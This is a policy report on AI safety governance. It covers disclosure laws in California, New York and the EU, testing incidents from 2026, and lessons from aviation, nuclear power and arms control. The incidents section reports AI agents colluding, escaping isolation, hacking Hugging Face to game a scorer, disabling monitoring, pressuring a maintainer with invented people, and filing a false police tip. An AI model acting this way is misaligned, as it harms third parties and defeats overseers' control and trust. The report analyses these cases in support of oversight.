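CSIS considers the exercise a demonstration of how well an AI agent can imitate Beijing. But the agent learned from past operations, and no Chinese government has yet had to decide what to do about an American project close to superintelligence. In RAND's Two Moonshots, China's actions are scripted, and the players choose only the American response. Intelligence Rising has a team that plays the Chinese government, but 21 of its 43 games took place in Britain and seven in the United States, and its mostly Western players were more comfortable in Western roles.

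Those players generally portrayed China as steadier than the United States and at least as careful about AI safety. This may reflect how British and American AI specialists see China more than how its leaders would act. That leaves an important gap in the evidence, because MAIM depends on how Beijing would respond to a threat of sabotage and whether it would make one.

Even the American teams only approximate a real US government. Of the 50 participants in the four Robot Insurgency runs, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts. One run had only one official. Players in a two-hour exercise don't have to answer to voters, generals or a president who has already made up his mind, and they can recommend a dangerous step without risking the consequences.

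Exercises are better at showing what officials would lack in a crisis. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three sessions that RAND and its partners ran with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each session, 15 to 20 officials played the cabinet of a government that had publicly backed FlowGPT, a fictional AI model that criminals were using for cyberattacks. A competing model then appeared with the same abilities, few safeguards and publicly available weights, and the government lost most of its leverage.

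The officials spent time debating whether they were facing a national crisis, because nobody had agreed in advance what would count as one. They considered international cooperation necessary but found negotiations too slow once the crisis had begun. They also had no reliable way to test the model themselves, so they depended on its developer to tell them how dangerous it was. Their American counterparts in Two Moonshots had a similar problem. When a company announced that it had reached AGI and asked for help, they first had to decide whether to believe it.

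## What are AI developers required to disclose, and to whom?

Disclosure laws are meant to let governments know how dangerous a model is before a crisis, so that officials don't have to ask its developer during one. By December 2026, California and the European Union had such laws in force for frontier developers, and New York's was due to take effect in January 2027.

### How disclosure could prevent a catastrophe

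The value of disclosure depends on what people do with the information. A government that hears about a near miss can warn other developers and power grid operators. Outside researchers can test a company's published safety claims, and a prosecutor can hold the company to its published promises. A company that sees its competitors taking precautions also has less reason to drop its own, just as a country in the coordination game should hold back once it is confident enough that its rival will.

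The laws so far mostly require companies to publish their plans and report their failures to governments privately. Confidential reports don't reassure competitors, so these laws will probably do more to warn governments than to reduce the pressure on companies to race.

### California, New York and the European Union

California's SB 53 (reproduced in the legal database AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) and New York's RAISE Act (final text in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026) share most of their definitions. The EU's AI Act covers far more kinds of AI than either. A voluntary code, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), spells out how developers of the most advanced general-purpose AI (GPAI) models can comply with the Act.

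| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 1, 2027 | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2, 2026 |
| Who has the main duties | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | Providers of the most advanced general-purpose models on the EU market |
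| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The Commission's AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

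Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a framework that explains how it identifies and reduces catastrophic risks, protects unreleased models from theft and manages the models it uses internally. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

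The developer must then follow its own framework, and the state's attorney general can sue if it doesn't. The company still chooses which commitments to make, and it can weaken them later as long as it publishes the revised framework and its reasons within 30 days. With each new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses, it must also send the Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use of its models.

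New York's legislature first passed a tougher bill, which allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first offense and $30 million for later ones, according to *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the milder final version on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The final law still goes further than California's in some respects. Large developers will need a current statement of their main owners on file before they can develop or operate a frontier model in the state, and the new office can write additional reporting rules.

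California's law protects whistleblowers better than the RAISE Act, which has no whistleblower section. A developer in California may not punish employees responsible for managing safety risks for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable manager about a violation or a catastrophic danger. If such an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Other staff must rely on California's general whistleblower law.

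People who work with AI providers can report violations to the EU's AI Office through a confidential online tool, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The code lists a ban on retaliation as one example of a healthy company culture, which is weaker protection than California's right to sue.

The EU differs most from the American states in what officials can do with the information. A provider must notify the Commission when it knows it is developing one of the most advanced models, so officials may hear of a model before its release. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, if talks with the company don't settle a concern, the AI Office can demand documents, require safety measures or have a model withdrawn from the market. It can also test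 a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to source code if needed, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Fines back up these powers, and those listed by the law firm WSGR could reach $300 million for a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

The Commission has used these powers cautiously. In October 2026 it sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about AI agents that had broken out of tests and hacked other organizations. Bloomberg's sources expected formal investigations in December or January, but the Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' answers, according to Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*.

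### Federal law and China

Congress had introduced bills but passed no comparable law when Fist, Khan and colleagues reviewed the options in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* in the second half of 2026. Their think tank, the Institute for Progress, supports more disclosure. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would require developers to report incidents within 72 hours and to report confidentially to the Commerce Department on the risks of models used internally. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June, would extend reporting to internal models that have proved able to speed up or automate AI research without being prompted to.

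The White House has tried to weaken state AI laws. IAPP reports that an executive order directs the Justice Department to sue states and threatens to cut their federal broadband funding. The order can't repeal a state law, though a court might strike one down. SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law preempts it, so Congress could replace California's rules with weaker ones. California could also accept federal incident reports in place of state ones, but only if the federal standard were at least roughly as strict.

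China's main rules for chatbots and similar services are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023. Providers whose public services could influence opinion or mobilize people must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities. If regulators ask, providers must explain where their training data came from and how their algorithms work. Chinese officials can therefore learn a lot about a product before it reaches the public. But the measures focus on the content users receive, and they exempt developers that don't offer a service to the public in mainland China.

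### One incident under each set of rules

Suppose a large American developer uses an unreleased model to help run its research. On December 7, 2026, its engineers discover that the model has deceived the company's monitoring system and broken into the network of a French hospital. The hospital has to cancel operations for two days. Nobody is hurt, and the damage comes to $5 million.

In California, the developer must first decide whether this is a "critical safety incident." SB 53 recognizes only four kinds:

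- Somebody gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

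The break-in is far too small to be a catastrophe and injured nobody, so only the rule on deception could apply. If the developer concludes that the model's behavior shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, it has until December 22 to tell the Office of Emergency Services. If it decides that the risk has not grown, it need not report the incident, although it might mention the break-in in its next summary of internal risks. If a reportable incident also put lives in imminent danger, the developer would have 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority.

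SB 53 would give the federal government no right to a report, though California could pass one on. The public might learn very little, because the reports are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027, the state will publish information about incidents once a year, but only in anonymous, combined form.

New York would receive no report if the incident happened in December. If it happened in January, it would raise the same question about deception, but the developer would have to report it within 72 hours of knowing enough to reasonably believe that a critical safety incident had occurred. That would make it harder for the developer to delay reporting by prolonging an internal investigation.

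A developer that had signed the EU code would have to report the cyberattack even though nobody was hurt. The report would probably be due to the AI Office by December 12, under the five-day deadline for cyberattacks. A two-day deadline applies to serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, but two days of canceled operations are probably reversible. The first report would describe the harm, the model and the known chain of events. The company would then send updates at least every four weeks until it had dealt with the problem, and a final report analyzing the causes within 60 days after that.

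The developer could object that the AI Act doesn't apply. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act excludes models used only for research before they reach the market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that a Commission official says the Act does apply if a model escapes from a test and affects the EU market. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers dispute this. The code partly supports the Commission because signatories promise to report serious incidents throughout a model's life, but the code is voluntary and can't extend the law.

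A company may disclose an incident before anyone has settled what it must disclose. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the European Commission about their agents' attacks before the public knew, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. They did so just before the Commission's enforcement powers began.

China's 2023 measures would not cover a model that a Chinese developer had never offered to the public, though the country's general cybersecurity rules might.

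### Outside assessors

All these reports depend on what a company notices and how it interprets the rules. Outside assessors could catch a problem that the company's own staff had missed or played down. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require a company to describe how it uses outside assessors, but not to give them access, so the company can choose who tests its models and how much they see.

In September 2026, California adopted SB 813, which creates a framework for independent AI safety assessments. Its sponsor, state senator Jerry McNerney, said Washington was "unable or unwilling" to act, in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. A companion law, AB 1405, sets up a registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, according to CIO Dive.

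### Are the reports worth the cost and the risk?

Companies that operate in California, New York and Europe will have to track several deadlines and definitions. A company with more than $500 million in revenue should be able to afford this, and both states let developers put the required information in the technical reports they already publish with new models. Smaller developers face lighter rules, which leaves a gap. They must report incidents and publish basic facts about their models, but they don't need a safety framework, and the states can fine only large developers for failing to report. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks too.

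A more serious objection is that a company could document a model thoroughly and the model could still be dangerous. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) graded SB 53 against ten principles for governing AI, found only partial or vague agreement, and questions whether a law centered on disclosure can deal adequately with catastrophic risk. A company now risks a penalty if it lies or ignores its own framework, but that helps only if the framework is strict enough. Neither state's law lets officials block a model because they consider the company's safeguards too weak. The EU's power to order safety measures is a better answer, provided the Commission is willing to use it against a company that resists.

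Disclosure could also help rivals copy American technology. Fist and colleagues argue that most frontier companies in the United States and China probably already understand the general measurements of AI progress, so publishing them would hardly change the balance between the two countries. They would keep some new breakthroughs secret. They want legal mandates to cover risk management, incidents, whistleblowers and the principles that models are trained to follow, while companies share the science voluntarily. This division is sensible because, in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, knowledge of capabilities can make a race more dangerous. SB 53 and the RAISE Act also let companies remove trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but companies must describe the kind of information they removed and keep the full version for five years.

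### Internal models and state projects

If a developer kept its most capable model for its own researchers and never released it, the public in the United States would get no report on that model. Large developers must describe in their frameworks how they manage internal use, but they send California only confidential summaries of their assessments of that use. The EU's research exclusion makes it uncertain how much the AI Office could demand before something went wrong.

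Internal models are the most likely to automate AI research, which Hendrycks and Khoja want to make the redline that triggers sabotage. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act specifically requires a company to report what share of its research AI does, or when people stop directing that research. Fist and colleagues find that companies disclose most information of this kind voluntarily or not at all. A government could therefore learn from a spy or a press release that a company had crossed the redline before it learned this from a required report.

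Government projects are even harder to monitor. SB 53 excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activities and does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. The RAISE Act applies only to people and nongovernmental organizations. A secret government model would also fall outside the EU's rules because it would not be on the European market. A federal Manhattan Project for AI could therefore build the world's most capable model without having to report under any of these laws.

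## Has disclosure revealed dangers in time?

In the summer of 2026, AI agents attacked real companies and people during tests that were supposed to be harmless. The developers and testers published a great deal about these incidents, but mostly after the damage was done. Some incidents had gone unnoticed for weeks.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face is an online platform where developers share AI models and data. From July 11 to 13, agents running OpenAI's models broke into its servers during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. They ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

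OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble much earlier. The company's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that an internal team noticed the messages and unauthorized internet access in late May. On June 27 a security alert led staff to the agents' message board, but Axios reports that on-call staff decided the test could continue. In early July the agents' activity crashed the server that held the board. The security team rebuilt the server without understanding what the messages meant, and the tests resumed.

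Hugging Face, the victim of the attack, disclosed it before OpenAI did. *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which Hugging Face published on July 16, described an attack by autonomous AI agents and said the company did not know which model was behind them. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as an ordinary customer to ask whether its own data was safe. Two days later, an alert about an intrusion into OpenAI's own systems led to the investigation that revealed its agents were responsible. OpenAI told the public on July 21, about eight weeks after its staff first saw the agents misbehaving.

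OpenAI already had automated monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it wasn't running them on this test. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be too optimistic, since OpenAI improved some of its monitoring knowing what had happened.

OpenAI also invited in two employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from the nonprofit Redwood Research. They spent six days at the company and received about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) corrected OpenAI's July announcement that the models broke in to obtain the test's solutions. The investigators found that the agents could already produce the answers and broke in mainly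 to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. This is more worrying if people rely on such tests to judge whether a model is safe.

OpenAI set the limits of the investigation. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), the agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the quality of its own investigation. Those are most of the things a regulator would want to know. OpenAI could also remove nonpublic information, though METR reports that it removed nothing important without saying so.

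The investigators had so much material that they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, to read most of it. They did not catch it lying but could not rule out that it had. They also admit that their worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions.

### Who heeded the warning?

OpenAI's announcement helped other developers look for similar problems. On July 30, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) cited it, disclosed three cases in which Claude models had broken into the systems of real organizations, and urged other labs to search their own records. Anthropic eventually searched 481 million transcripts and found four models that had reached the open internet, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts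 to find four models*. All four cases came from tests built by the same outside company, which had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but the tests were connected by mistake.

Anthropic's first explanation of the incidents placed too little blame on its models. In a letter to Congress, it said the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration," but it later walked back the letter, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. In a later assessment, Anthropic found that Claude tended to disregard evidence that it was on the real internet and was willing to take harmful actions to complete a task. Anthropic has agreed to let METR investigate for at least eight weeks.

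The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, did not act on the warning soon enough. Between July 25 and 28, within a week of OpenAI's announcement, agents in one of its hacking tests targeted real people and organizations. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 such actions in 10 of 122 test runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. In the most serious case, Claude tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm.

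AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, as was common in such tests, and had switched off the developers' filters against hacking. It admits that it should have reconsidered the internet access sooner as models improved. OpenAI had described agents escaping from isolation, so testers who had never cut their agents off from the internet may not have seen that the lesson applied to them. AISI had no monitor dedicated to the test, but its general security system detected unusual traffic, and staff stopped everything within an hour of the alert.

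METR had given an even earlier public warning in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examined the risks from agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with the companies' cooperation. METR had documented dozens of incidents across the major companies, The Decoder reports. The general danger was therefore public before the Hugging Face attack, but outsiders did not know that one company's agents were already communicating and reaching the internet. In June, that information would have been far more useful than a general warning.

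### The Philadelphia police tip

On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 used a form on a Philadelphia police website to claim it had seen somebody near the scene of an unsolved murder. Anthropic had asked it to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit filling in forms, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*.

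Anthropic discovered the tip 72 days later, on September 28, and told the police nine days after that. The police had not known about the tip because their website had marked it as spam, so it never reached a detective. They called the delay "unacceptable."

The tip was one of several unintended actions, some on government websites, that Anthropic made public on October 9. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) reports that in most of them, Claude had worked around a restriction when it couldn't complete a task. By October 9, Anthropic had notified every agency involved and briefed the White House. It considers the real-world impact minimal, and the evidence so far supports that. The delay is more worrying than the tip, because an agent that did something worse on an obscure website might also have gone unnoticed for ten weeks.

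| Incident | Time until the operator knew | How the public learned | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | Nine days from the break-in, though staff saw earlier warnings | The victim's announcement, then OpenAI's | OpenAI paused some training, extended its monitoring and told staff to halt activity if they can't dismiss a severe alert within 30 minutes |
| Attack on a software project in AISI's test | About three days | AISI's own report | AISI will require a reason for internet access and is adding live monitoring |
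| False tip to Philadelphia police | 72 days | Anthropic's report and a police statement | Anthropic ended the test and added a check to future ones, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* |

None of these cases became public through a mandatory incident report, though the European Commission heard about some of them early and California may have received confidential reports. Victims and the companies, through their own searches, did most of the detecting, and the law cannot make a company report something it hasn't noticed.

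### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Before anything goes wrong, outside reviewers can also examine a company's argument that its models are safe. Anthropic publishes risk reports that make this argument. One report claimed that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models automating research. METR examined this claim in its May 2026 *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* and did not think the report adequately supported it.

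In its August report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning AI that acts against its developers' intentions, from "very low" to "low." METR reviewed the report's section on misalignment in October. Its best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or the training meant to make the models behave well. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

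Anthropic also showed METR examples that it left out of the published report. These led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Reassurance based on a model's limits lasts only until a more capable model arrives. In November METR found that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR disclosed that the published version leaves out some of the findings that most influenced its conclusions about risk, in a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Sam McCandlish, a cofounder of Anthropic, accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could show other companies how to go faster. His concern is reasonable, but the cuts leave everyone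 else relying on METR's judgment.

The August report also shows how the public can overlook a serious disclosure. Anthropic has filters that stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. From May 2025 to April 2026, these filters were off for 133 million chats with contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic disclosed this itself in the 186-page report, four months after the gap closed, but most press coverage led with the new misalignment rating.

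### California's lawsuit and the European investigations

Prosecutors can demand information that companies prefer not to disclose. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with a subpoena on September 30 and sued it on November 16. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 of them. The complaint presumably uses "lost control" loosely.

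The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, both far older than the state's AI rules. Bonta calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable," arguing that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). The state also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling its investigations (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, 2026). OpenAI responds that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major lab has identified, and that it has made an "extensive and transparent effort" to address the problem (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). No court has ruled on these claims yet.

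The fines are small. The state wants $2,500 from each of two OpenAI entities for each violation, so each entity would pay $200,000 if a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations. A court could count violations differently, and Bonta is also asking for any profits from the practices. More importantly, he wants a court order that would force OpenAI to change how it develops and tests models.

The suit may also make companies more reluctant to publish. Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's own October report that some of its internal agents could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). A company's lawyers could conclude that publishing less is safer, or equally that silence is risky, because Bonta also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safety practices.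 The effect will depend on whether the court penalizes OpenAI for incidents it disclosed or for those it did not disclose.

The European Commission has been slower. By December 4 it had only sent requests for information, in October, although Bloomberg reported that day that it could open formal investigations before the end of the month. If the AI Act does not cover models still in testing, the Commission could lack power over the kind of work that led to the summer's attacks.

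### Scoring the developers

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies on what they disclose. They get one point for each of 100 yes-or-no indicators they meet, such as publishing the sources of their training data or the computing power they used. The third edition, from December 2025, covered 13 companies. The average score fell to 40 from 58 the year before, partly because the indicators became stricter and secretive companies were added.

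IBM scored 95, Anthropic 46, Google 41, OpenAI 35, Meta 31, and xAI and Midjourney 14 each. The developers whose models pose the greatest risks thus scored far below the top score.

For another scorecard, the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, a panel of experts grades companies on safety as well as openness. The December 2025 edition gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and xAI, Meta and three Chinese developers grades in the D range. These grades depend more on opinion than the transparency scores do, but they cover matters closer to catastrophic risk.

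Hugging Face would have had no warning from either scorecard. The scorecards can show that a company has published its policy on monitoring, but not that somebody forgot to apply it to a particular test. They are more useful for showing which companies publish too little for outsiders to check them.

### What aviation and nuclear power learned from near misses

In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake on the same approach. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's pilots.

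The United States responded with the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has collected confidential reports from pilots, air traffic controllers and others since 1976. NASA receives the reports, removes the names and warns the rest of the industry about hazards. The Federal Aviation Administration pays for the system but chose NASA to run it, because pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licenses. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days usually escapes a fine or suspension, though this protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes. Since reporting is voluntary, the system can't measure how common a problem is, but it is much better at finding hazards that nobody knew about.

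The agents' messages in May were the kind of near miss that such a system is meant to catch. But so few companies develop frontier AI that removing a company's name from a report would often fail to hide its identity. Pilots know when they have nearly hit a mountain, whereas Anthropic had to search its records to learn what Claude had done. A reporting system for AI would therefore need good monitoring inside the companies as well as a trustworthy recipient for the reports. METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate or at least review the most serious ones, according to The Decoder. This is closer to how governments investigate plane crashes.

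The nuclear industry also missed a warning. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio, and the operators misread what was happening but recovered in time. The lesson did not reach the operators of Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where a similar valve stuck open in March 1979 and part of the reactor's core melted.

That December, the American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include engineers from other utilities, inspect each plant about every two years. INPO keeps its grades from the public but shares them with chief executives, who don't like their peers to see them at the bottom. A poor grade can also raise a plant's insurance premium. Emergency shutdowns became much rarer over the next two decades, though government regulation also became stricter after the accident. But years of inspections by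 INPO and the government didn't stop acid from eating almost through the reactor's steel lid at the Davis-Besse plant, where workers discovered the damage in 2002.

Peer pressure worked partly because the utilities mostly served separate regions and shared the consequences of an accident. Another meltdown could have turned the public against every plant, and federal law required all the utilities to help pay for the damage. AI developers share the first of these risks, since a catastrophe caused by one could bring strict regulation for all. But they compete for the same customers, and disclosing the details of a serious incident may show competitors how a developer trains its models.

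Some developers have begun to accept something like resident inspectors. Anthropic announced in October that six METR staff would get access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI reached agreements with four outside organizations in November. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions, while OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. These arrangements should make it harder for a warning to stay within one team for weeks, although the companies agreed to them voluntarily.

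INPO could rely on a regulator with the power to stop a plant's operation. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators were sleeping on duty. INPO then sent a scathing letter to the plant's owner, whose chief executive soon left. METR can write an equally scathing report, but no American agency has comparable power to stop a developer's tests. The nearest equivalent is the court order that California is seeking against OpenAI.

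## What does the history of arms control teach about treaties and inspections?

No regulator can shut down a superpower's weapons program, so foreign inspectors get in only if the government agrees, and governments have usually refused. Coe and Vaynman (2019) note in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the world's armed forces cost about $2.7 trillion in 2016. They ask why rivals who spend heavily to keep up with each other seldom agree to spend less, when both would be better off if they did.

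Coe and Vaynman argue that arms control is rare partly because of a transparency-security trade-off. Inspections must reveal enough to catch cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather use what it has learned to attack or outbuild its rival. Inspectors searching a base for banned missiles, for example, also learn how well the base is defended and what else is there. The usual explanation for the rarity of arms control is that each side fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman find this incomplete, because a government could prove its honesty by letting inspectors look wherever they liked.

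### How much inspection is enough, and how much is too much

In their model, one state might secretly arm and another monitors it. Five quantities matter:

- *m* is the chance that one period of secret work produces the banned weapon.
- *t* is the chance that the monitoring state notices secret work that hasn't yet succeeded.
- *k* is the cost of the work.
- *M* is how much the weapon would improve the cheater's position.
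- *S* is what the two sides together save by having an agreement instead of a war or an arms race.

If both sides value the future almost as much as the present, secret cheating doesn't pay when

[*m* + *t*(1 − *m*)]*S* ≥ *mM* − *k*.

The part in brackets is the chance that the cheating is discovered, either because the other side notices it or because the finished weapon appears. *S* is the most the cheater can lose, since the other side won't reward good behavior with more than the agreement saves. With the made-up values *m* = 0.1, *M* = 60, *k* = 1 and *S* = 10, monitoring must catch at least 44 percent of secret work in each period, or slightly more if the inspections themselves weaken the state.

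No terms will keep both sides in the agreement if inspections improve the monitoring state's prospects in a war by more than *S* − *mM* + *k*, which is 5 in this example. If the weapon becomes quicker to build and *m* rises to 0.15, monitoring must catch at least 76 percent of secret work, and this limit falls to 2. A faster technology therefore requires closer inspection, but the agreement can survive less of the military advantage that inspection gives.

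The trade-off is worse when inspectors have to look more closely and when they would find more sensitive secrets unrelated to the treaty. Factories that make material for nuclear bombs are large, slow and few. Turning the material into a bomb is quick, and a government can disguise it as ordinary explosives testing at any of its military bases. A ban on making the material is therefore much easier to check than a ban on building the bomb.

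Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's most striking case. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States wanted proof that Iraq had given up weapons of mass destruction. By 1996 Iraq had suspended its programs, planning to resume them later, but it kept blocking inspectors. The office that had hidden the weapons also guarded Saddam Hussein. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed involved Saddam's palaces or his security service. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt, and the United States invaded in 2003.

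Coe and Vaynman argue that without the trade-off, Iraq would have allowed full inspections and there would have been no war. That goes further than the evidence, because the United States had been trying to overthrow Saddam for years. They also rely largely on what officials believed at the time to judge how severe the trade-off was, and an official may call something a vital secret because it is embarrassing. But their other cases, from the interwar years and the Cold War, show a similar pattern under very different governments.

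### Treaties without inspectors

Rivals can avoid the trade-off between checking compliance and exposing their weaknesses if spies and satellites can do all the checking. In 1922 Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy limited their battleships without any inspections, because a battleship took years to build in an open shipyard. Those limits lasted until the mid-1930s. The five countries could not agree on limits for armies or aircraft. A factory that made airliners could soon make bombers, so such limits would have required inspectors. Britain's navy minister worried that inspectors would see the "bareness of the cupboard," and that France would then stop believing Britain's promise to defend it.

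Satellites later made missile silos easy to count as well. Talks on freezing the number of nuclear missiles failed in 1964, but similar talks succeeded in 1972. Coe and Vaynman credit the satellites that came into use in between.

Hendrycks and colleagues cite the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty as the precedent for an agreement not to fortify AI projects. It allowed each superpower a small number of interceptors at two sites, later reduced to one, and prohibited interference with the satellites used to verify compliance. In 1983, American satellites discovered a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia that violated the treaty. The radar was still years from completion, so the United States could protest without rushing to respond. The Soviet Union eventually admitted the violation and dismantled the radar.

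The United States and the Soviet Union didn't need the same motives to agree to the ABM Treaty. John D. Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) finds that the Nixon administration combined several aims in the talks, including disarmament, stability and American advantage. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002. An agreement against fortifying data centers would resemble the treaty only in part. Satellites can show a bunker under construction but not whether a company has improved its defenses against hackers, and an inspector who checked those defenses would learn how to get past them.

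The Biological Weapons Convention banned a whole class of weapons that satellites could not count, and it had no inspectors. States could complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there. The Soviet Union joined the convention and then built the largest biological weapons program in history, with tens of thousands of workers, much of it inside a supposedly civilian organization called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992.

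Negotiators spent much of the 1990s drafting inspection rules for the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, raising both of the problems Coe and Vaynman describe. It argued that inspections would be too weak to catch cheats and would also reveal the secrets of its biodefense programs and drug companies.

### Treaties that let rivals inspect

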